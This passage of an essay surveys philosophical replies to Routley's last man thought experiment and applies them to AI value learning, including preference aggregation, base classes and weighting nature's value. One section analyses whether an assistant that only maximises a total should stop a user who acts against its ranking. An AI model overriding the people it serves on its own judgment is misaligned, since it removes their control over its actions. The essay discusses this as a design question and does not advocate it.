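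Altshuler objects to the appeal to gratitude. If John helps me move house, I feel grateful, but less so if I learn that he came only to get closer to my friend Jamie. Gratitude depends on the helper's intentions, and nature has none. This objection applies to philosophers who say we owe nature gratitude in the ordinary sense. It is weaker against Hill, because he puts the word in quotation marks when he applies it to nature and claims only that people who cherish nothing tend to be ungrateful to one another.

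Altshuler proposes that we have direct obligations only to human beings, but also an indirect obligation to experience nature as if it placed obligations on us. On this view, the last man presumably violates an obligation to himself, since no other human is left.

### The wishes of the dead and the lives of animals

Some philosophers think we can condemn the last man using existing moral theories. Robert Elliot agreed that wiping out species seems wrong and asked whether we could explain this without giving their continued existence any intrinsic value. A preference utilitarian, who thinks we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, can offer an explanation. Many people want forests and animals to survive them. If wishes about the world after one's death count, the last man frustrates the wishes of millions of dead people.

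This reply may undermine the first premise of Routley's original argument. If frustrating the wishes of the dead harms them, then the last man does harm others, and the freedom principle forbids what he does. Routley would have resisted this, because he distinguished harming people from acting against their interests.

But the last man's own wishes count too. If he arranges for everything to die after he does, his desire for a lifeless earth is a wish about the world after his death, like the wishes of the nature lovers before him. Their wishes probably outweigh his because he is one person against many, but in the last people version of the case, the destroyers are very numerous. Suppose also that everybody who ever lived preferred quarries to forests. A reader who still condemns the destruction must have some reason other than the wishes of the dead.

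A sentientist can reply more simply that even a painless death wrongs the animals, so the example shows only that morality extends beyond humans to other creatures that feel. This reply gives up anthropocentrism without granting that forests have value in themselves. The Singapore survey gives it some support. Lan and colleagues compared six measures of what participants valued and found that the belief that sentient organisms are valuable in themselves best predicted condemnation of the last human. Similar beliefs about non-sentient organisms and ecosystems predicted it almost as strongly, so the result does not show that people were thinking only of the animals.

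Testing sentientism requires removing the animals from the story. Kaarlaakso describes two such cases besides the Routleys' own. In 1981 Attfield imagined a man who has outlived every other sentient being and will die within minutes. Attfield thinks the man does nothing wrong if he destroys all the materials from which diamonds could form, and concludes that mere variety in nature has no value in itself. But he thinks the man does wrong if he cuts down the last elm, which could otherwise have saved its species, even though no sentient life will ever evolve from it. The man destroys something needlessly in both cases, so if Attfield's verdicts are right, a dislike of pointless destruction cannot explain why only one of the acts is wrong.

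Mary Anne Warren's 1983 case removes the destructive man almost entirely. An escaped virus will kill all animals, including humans, within weeks. The same laboratory holds a second virus that would kill all plants, but so slowly that the last plant would outlive the last animal. Someone could release it without anybody knowing, and no sentient being would suffer. Warren asks why it should not be released. Anyone who thinks it better to keep the second virus contained seems to attribute some value to plants. A sentientist can still answer, as in the Routleys' plant-only cases, that it makes no difference whether the plants are destroyed.

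### A broader idea of human value

The philosopher Bryan Norton thought the debate relied on too narrow an idea of what humans care about. In a 1984 article he distinguished felt preferences from considered preferences. Felt preferences are whatever a person happens to want, while considered preferences are those the person would have after careful deliberation, in light of a defensible view of the world. Strong anthropocentrists count only the satisfaction of felt preferences. Norton's weak anthropocentrism also gives weight to ideals and to experiences that change what people want. For example, a logger who spends time in an old forest may come to think his wish to cut it down was a poor one. The forest was then valuable to him in a way the price of its timber does not measure.

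Norton was not convinced that the last man case refutes anthropocentrism, because too little had been said about what counts as a human interest. A weak anthropocentrist can criticise the man for acting on a preference that would not survive reflection, which works if he is bored or spiteful. But if he has deliberated carefully and still wants everything dead, Norton's followers have to either permit the act or say that no defensible view of the world could support it. If they say the latter, they would have to explain why without appealing to the value of what he destroys. Keekok Lee made a related point in 1993 about the range of views the argument targets. She distinguished several kinds of instrumentalism, some of which include nature's psychological and aesthetic uses, and examined the last person argument against each.

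Relational value is a more recent way of broadening human-centred value. The philosopher Barbara Muraca developed the idea, and an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity has since adopted it. On this view, nature matters because of its special relationships with people. They depend on it for their survival, their identity and the meaning of their lives, but it is not simply a tool for obtaining those things. Lan and colleagues designed their experiment to test this view. Half the participants read that humans had depended on nature before the war, and half read that humans no longer did. If people condemned the last human because of that dependence, the first group should have condemned him more, but the two groups' average ratings were almost the same, at 5.37 and 5.39. Participants' agreement with statements about their own affinity with nature also predicted their verdicts much less well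 than their beliefs about intrinsic value did. Lan and colleagues caution that other versions of relational value might fare better, especially for people attached to a particular place.

Tim Hayward, a political philosopher, argued in 1997 that some anthropocentrism is unavoidable in any ethic, because humans have to choose their own standards of judgement and can choose them only from a human point of view. Routley's readers do judge from a human point of view, but they can still conclude that forests matter for their own sake. Hayward did not use his argument to excuse human chauvinism, which he thought people could and should avoid.

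### Must value come back to human interests?

In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism* (1979), Routley and Routley examined arguments that only a human-centred ethic is possible. One argument simply defined value as benefit to people. The Routleys compared this to defending a club's discriminatory admissions policy by citing the club's rules, since the same method could define value as benefit to white men.

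Another reply was to find a characteristic that justifies humans' privileged place. The Routleys set three conditions. All properly functioning humans must have the characteristic, including infants, no nonhuman may have it, and it must explain why those who lack it may be used as mere instruments. They went through more than two dozen candidates, among them using tools, having a sense of shame and being able to laugh, and found that each failed at least one condition. If reasoning means doing logic or proving theorems, many people lack it, and if it means solving practical problems, many animals have it. They also asked why reasoning of either kind should decide the matter rather than an ability to mix concrete.

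They gave most attention to an argument that they had never seen anyone state in full, but which they thought lay behind the claim that there is no coherent alternative:

- **A.** The preference rankings of valuers determine what has value.
- **B.** The interests of valuers determine their preference rankings.
- **C.** Valuers are humans.
- **D.** Therefore human interests determine what has value.

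"Determine" has to mean "determine completely", because a human chauvinist cannot allow anything else to count. The Routleys accepted that the argument is valid, so they had to reject a premise.

They found faults in A and C but thought a defender could repair both. Premise A is not quite right because people can prefer what they value less, as someone may prefer a trashy film to a great one. A defender can replace preference rankings with the value rankings of appropriate valuers and adjust B to match. Premise C seems false because some humans are not valuers and some valuers may not be human. Replacing "humans" with "persons" helps, and the conclusion then concerns the interests of persons. This changes what the Routleys call the base class, the set of individuals whose interests the theory adds up. The argument would run the same way if the base class were animals or all sentient creatures.

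The Routleys rejected only Premise B outright. To show what is wrong with it, they compared the argument to a familiar argument for egoism. The egoist says that people always act on their own preferences, and that these preferences always reflect their self-interest, so everybody always acts out of self-interest. Most philosophers think this fails because a preference can be mine without being a preference for my own advantage. A parent who goes hungry so that a child can eat acts on their own preference, but not for their own benefit. The Routleys argued that the same holds for groups. Humans set up their own values, but it does not follow that they do so for human benefit. The Routleys therefore renamed the original argument "the Group Selfishness argument".

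Their counterexamples include environmentalists who work to protect a wilderness from development that would benefit people. A defender of B can reply, as egoists do, that such people must have an interest in the wilderness, perhaps because they enjoy knowing it exists. The Routleys answered that this stretches the word "interests" to cover whatever people value. B then becomes true, but D means only that valuers' values determine what has value, which any environmentalist can accept. If "interests" keeps its ordinary meaning of advantage, D does threaten environmental ethics, but B is false. The argument seems convincing because people shift between the two meanings.

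This objection also applies to a version based on the social contract, which holds that moral principles bind us only because people have agreed to them, and that people agree only to what serves their own interests. The Routleys pointed out that people sometimes make contracts to protect rivers or buildings, which have no interests. They also rejected the idea that contracts create all obligations, because it leaves babies, and adults who choose not to join, unprotected unless someone agrees to protect them. They instead pictured obligations as a set of rings. Only free and responsible agents can owe each other the duties that arise from contracts. The duty not to cause suffering extends to all sentient creatures, and some more limited duties extend to trees and rocks.

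If premise B were true in its strong sense, one could find out what is valuable, as the Routleys put it, by checking what is to the advantage of humans or of some other base class. If B is false, a complete record of what benefits people could leave out things they value. Its failure does not show that forests have value of their own, or that the last man acts wrongly. A person can give up B and still hold that only humans matter, but can no longer defend that view as the only coherent option.

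## What a system that learns human values should count

Near the end of the 1973 paper, Routley turned from the freedom principle to a method that economists and many moral philosophers use. They pick a base class, find out what its members prefer, and rank outcomes by adding up those preferences. Routley objected that the ranking depends on what those members happen to know and care about. In a passage Lamb quotes, he called human interests and preferences "far too parochial" to settle what is environmentally desirable.

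Many proposals for making AI systems behave well use value learning. Developers don't specify what the system should aim at, but have it infer this from what people choose, say or judge. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, has described machines whose "only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences". Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, uses the term "social choice ethics" for proposals that match a system's values to some aggregate of society's. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that work on value alignment tends to rely on such aggregation, often only implicitly. Routley was writing about economics and ethics, so applying his criticism to machines is an inference from his text.

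### Mistaken, missing and hostile preferences

One of Routley's examples concerns farmers who detest dingoes because of false data. Suppose a system learns from a farmer who rates poisoning the local dingoes at 0.8 and leaving them alone at 0.3, because he believes they kill fifty of his lambs a year. When he learns that they actually kill two, his rating for poisoning drops to 0.1, and the system should now leave the dingoes alone. Correcting the farmer's mistake is enough to change what the system should do, without anyone having to claim that dingoes are valuable for their own sake.

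The blue whale example shows a different failure. Routley pointed out that if nobody in the base class had heard of blue whales, or nobody "cared a jot" about them, an economist who followed this method would find no reason to save them. The total in favour of the whales would be zero, even though no one had judged that they should die. A film about whales might help if people had never heard of them, but the total stays at zero if the audience still doesn't care. If a value learner's designer fills every gap in the data with a zero, the system will count people who have never heard of whales as not caring about them.

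The last man may know exactly what a forest is and still want to destroy it. The Routleys thought that accurate information mattered a great deal to environmental ethics, and that people should learn, for example, how wild animals live and whether destructive industries are really necessary or profitable. But they admitted that such information never conclusively supports a change of ethic, since someone can accept all of it and still reject the evaluation. A course in ecology might change the last man's mind. If it doesn't, the system has no factual error to correct.

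### An assistant for the last man

Imagine the last man asks an AI assistant to run the machinery that will painlessly kill everything. He values destruction at 1 and restraint at 0. The assistant adds up the values of whatever it counts and picks the option with the higher total.

It might also count the wishes of the dead, as Elliot's preference utilitarian would. Suppose 100 of them left records, 30 wanted living things to survive, the rest expressed no view, and each wish has a tenth of the weight of a living person's. Or it might count 1,000 animals, each with an interest in staying alive worth 0.01, or give nature a weight of its own, *v*.

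| What the assistant counts | Destruction | Restraint | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last man | 1 | 0 | Destroys |
| The last man and the dead | 1 | 3 | Spares |
| The last man and the animals | 1 | 10 | Spares |
| The last man and nature itself | 1 | *v* | Spares if *v* is greater than 1 |

The second and third results are fragile. If only five of the dead had cared about nature, restraint would score 0.5 and the assistant would destroy everything. If the assistant counts animals' suffering but not their interest in staying alive, it counts painless killing as no harm to them, and restraint scores 0 again. Restraint also scores 0 if the animals have already died and only plants are left.

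Giving nature some weight is not enough either. At *v* = 0.5 the assistant gives the forests some value but still fells them. At *v* = 5 it refuses one last man but obeys ten, if each of them values destruction at 1. A designer who agrees with Routley about the last people, who are very numerous, therefore has to set *v* extremely high or stop deciding by adding up values. The units are also arbitrary, because nothing in the last man's behaviour shows how his 1 compares with an animal's 0.01, so someone has to decide.

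Refusing to help the last man is also different from stopping him. If *v* is greater than 1, an assistant that only tries to bring about the best total should stop him when he picks up an axe himself. Routley argued that the man's act is impermissible, but that does not settle whether a machine may prevent it. A designer who wants the assistant only to refuse has to give the assistant a limit on its own conduct as well as a ranking of outcomes.

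A system is unlikely to serve a last man, but a base class of one is common. Baum notes that research on value alignment often concerns a single person's values, in which case only that person has standing, meaning that only his values go into the result. Other people still exist and may object, but an assistant that learns only from its user calculates as if he were the last man.

A larger base class can also shrink. Baum imagines someone who wants an AI system to adopt his ethical framework and kills everyone who supports a different one. If the system follows the aggregate values of everyone currently alive, it will then adopt his framework, and this rule may have given him an incentive to kill. Baum sees a real parallel in the genocide of Indigenous peoples, which leaves their values underrepresented in any such aggregate. The Routleys' sacred place is similar, since a system that polls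 the living would find no objection to the uranium mine once the tribe was gone.

A designer could respond by continuing to count people killed to change the result. Baum argues that such a rule needs an ethical standard from outside the aggregate, because the rule helps determine what the aggregate is. Even with that standard, the rule would not cover Routley's case, because his last man may simply have survived without killing anybody.

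### Learning the concern people already have

A designer might keep the method and rely on the data. Most people in the Singapore survey condemned the last human, so a system that learned from their judgements would presumably learn to rate what he does as at least somewhat wrong. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) gives this approach some support. It argues that in practice designers can align a system only with beliefs about value, not with value itself, and that this may be the best course even if those beliefs do not correspond to any independent reality. On this view, a designer need not work out where a forest's value comes from before building a system that protects the forest.

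What such a system learns depends on what it observes. People can prefer things they value less, so a record of their purchases may leave out convictions they would express if asked. The Routleys contrasted two people in a forest with nobody else in earshot. One keeps her voice down out of respect for the forest and its animals. The other thinks of the forest as a convenience and makes as much noise as he likes, though he might be quieter if he thought he was disturbing someone. A system that observed them only in company could easily conclude that they had the same values.

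Suppose the system observes people well and finds that they care about nature. Routley's objection is that this would be "a happy accident". Lamb makes the same point about preference utilitarianism, under which the last man acts wrongly only if enough people have the right preferences. If people prefer to live by the freedom principle, the theory supports that principle. The Routleys raised a related objection to the social contract. If a river's protection depends on a human sponsor who is free to refuse, the river itself creates no obligation. A forest in the care of a value learner would likewise create no obligation itself, because its protection would depend on what people value.

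What a system values also depends on when it stops learning. If it stopped before the catastrophe, it would keep whatever concern for nature it had learned from billions of people, but if it kept adjusting to its living users, it would gradually replace that concern with the last man's wishes.

### Idealising the preferences

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a very powerful system should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". According to *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), the system would start from people's existing ethical views and work out which views they would ideally hold if they were as smart as the system itself. This would correct the farmers' mistake about dingoes and reveal what people would think of blue whales if they knew about them.

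Extrapolating the last man's volition would help only if greater intelligence would make him care about forests. The Routleys' admission about information suggests that it might not. Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate the volition of humankind, so other people's wishes might outweigh those of one destructive person. But the last man is the only human left, so there would be no other wishes to count unless the system also extrapolated from the dead.

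The Routleys' ideal valuers are of little use to a value learner, which has data only about actual people. In a note to their 1979 paper, they acknowledged that on this sort of analysis, the interests humans actually have would no longer be a guide to values. One would need the interests of hypothetical valuers instead.

In 1986 Routley, by then named Sylvan, wrote that actual people come to know what is valuable mainly through feeling, much as they learn about colours through sight. He thought feelings can be wrong, as perceptions can. He therefore discounted some judges, such as those who are drunk or drugged, and preferred others, such as those with suitable training. On his account, a theory of value then separates correct responses from incorrect ones.

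A designer who idealises the last man's preferences also needs such a theory. If idealising him only means making him sober and well informed, he may still want everything dead. If it also means making him respond properly to forests, he will spare them, but only because the designer has already decided that forests deserve it.

### A wider base class

Baum divides the design of a social choice system into three decisions: whose values to include (standing), how to identify those values (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). He argues that designers have to make all three at the start and cannot "let the AI figure it out". In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Similarly, if a system starts by counting only humans, then humans alone decide whether it should also count animals.

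Giving standing to animals would stop the last man in the example, provided that the system counts their interest in staying alive. Baum mentions writers who have considered standing for plants, ecosystems and the nonliving environment. But a tree has no ethical views for a system to aggregate. The designer would have to attribute interests to it instead and infer what they are. Baum does not consider promoting interests a form of social choice, because people do not always value what is good for them.

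*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* says that a system that adds up interests needs principles for deciding whose interests count, and that it may still overlook considerations such as the intrinsic value of the environment. The Routleys would have agreed. They allowed that replacing humans with persons or sentient creatures makes the base class less arbitrary, but objected that anything outside it still has value only as a means. In their picture of obligations as rings, no single base class is right for all of morality.

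A designer could instead narrow the base class. Baum considers whether to exclude antisocial people, such as serial killers, as some democracies bar convicted felons from voting. He warns that ideas about who is mentally or morally unfit have changed greatly over time. In Routley's example, excluding the last man leaves the base class empty, so both options score 0 and the assistant has no reason to prefer a living earth to a dead one.

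### Giving nature direct weight

The remaining option is to put *v* into the system and leave it there whatever people turn out to prefer. Baum calls such an ethical view "predetermined", and one of his examples is a system that maximises the fitness of ecosystems. A system with that single goal might treat people very badly. The Routleys' 1980 model is less extreme because its goal is the best combination of human welfare with diversity, naturalness and the other qualities they valued in natural systems.

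A system told to maximise diversity alone would go wrong too, as the Routleys' example of exotic trees in a rainforest shows. They compared diversity to pleasure, which they thought was good in itself but not when, for example, someone enjoys secretly mistreating an animal.

The Routleys argued that if human welfare took priority in every serious conflict, nature would have very little weight in those cases, or none, as happens in the example when *v* is below 1. They also rejected the milder view that humans always matter more than other animals, because it would require someone with one place left in a boat to save Adolf Hitler rather than a wombat that had never harmed anybody.

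The Routleys gave no numbers for any of this, and it is not always clear what the numbers should measure. Lamb notes that they sometimes wrote as if diversity itself were the valuable thing. He thinks they should have said that the forest is valuable and that its diversity helps to make it so. A system that counts only the amount of diversity could clear one forest and grow an equally diverse one elsewhere without recording any loss. But if the forest itself matters, the system would have destroyed something valuable, even if the replacement is just as good.

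Thompson's objection about mass extinctions is especially awkward for a system that adds up value over time. Suppose a living earth is worth 10 units every million years, and destruction reduces this to 0 for five million years, until new plants and animals restore it to 10. Over 100 million years, restraint yields 1,000 units and destruction yields 950. The system would rate destruction as the better choice if people gained more than 50 units from it. If it compared only the value at the end of the period, it would register no loss. Thompson pointed out that preservationists would condemn the destruction just as strongly if they knew that the earth would recover. She concluded that they really want people to live more respectfully with nature, and that this demand does not follow from giving value to the properties of natural systems.

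Lamb replies that deliberate destruction violates naturalness, which gives the designer another factor to weigh but no rule for weighing it. Thompson asked in 1990 how an environmental ethic could justify not preventing natural events that threaten an ecosystem's stability and diversity. Val Plumwood replied that naturalness does not automatically override other values when they conflict. Lamb compares the problem to the dispute over the Yellowstone fires of the late 1980s. Americans argued then about whether to let naturally caused fires burn, and a system managing a national park would need to settle that question before a fire started.

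A designer who thinks the last man acts wrongly, but doubts that forests have intrinsic value, could avoid *v* by forbidding the system to wipe out species. Routley suggested a similar ban in 1973. Such a ban would apply however many last people there were, and no one would have to compare a forest with a human wish. But a strict ban would also protect the parasites that cause malaria. If the designer exempts them, someone has to decide which species are worth the harm they do, which again requires choosing weights.

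Whoever chooses the weight or the ban is imposing it on people who may disagree. Yudkowsky objected to this sort of power, because he thought that the people who program an AI have no prior claim to "a vote larger than anyone else". If a company sets *v* at 2, its opinion of forests overrides the last man's, and in ordinary life it would override many users' opinions. Baum answers that designers cannot avoid imposing some ethical views, because they have to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Leaving nature out is one of those decisions. Lamb similarly remarks that if giving something a high intrinsic value requires justification, so does giving it a value of zero.

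This removes any presumption in favour of *v* = 0, but it does not determine which number a company should use or entitle the company to choose one. A legislature would have a better claim to decide. It could set *v* for the forests' own sake, and that weight would apply whatever a particular user wanted, even after everyone who had voted for it was dead. But a legislature elected by Routley's last people might well set *v* at 0.
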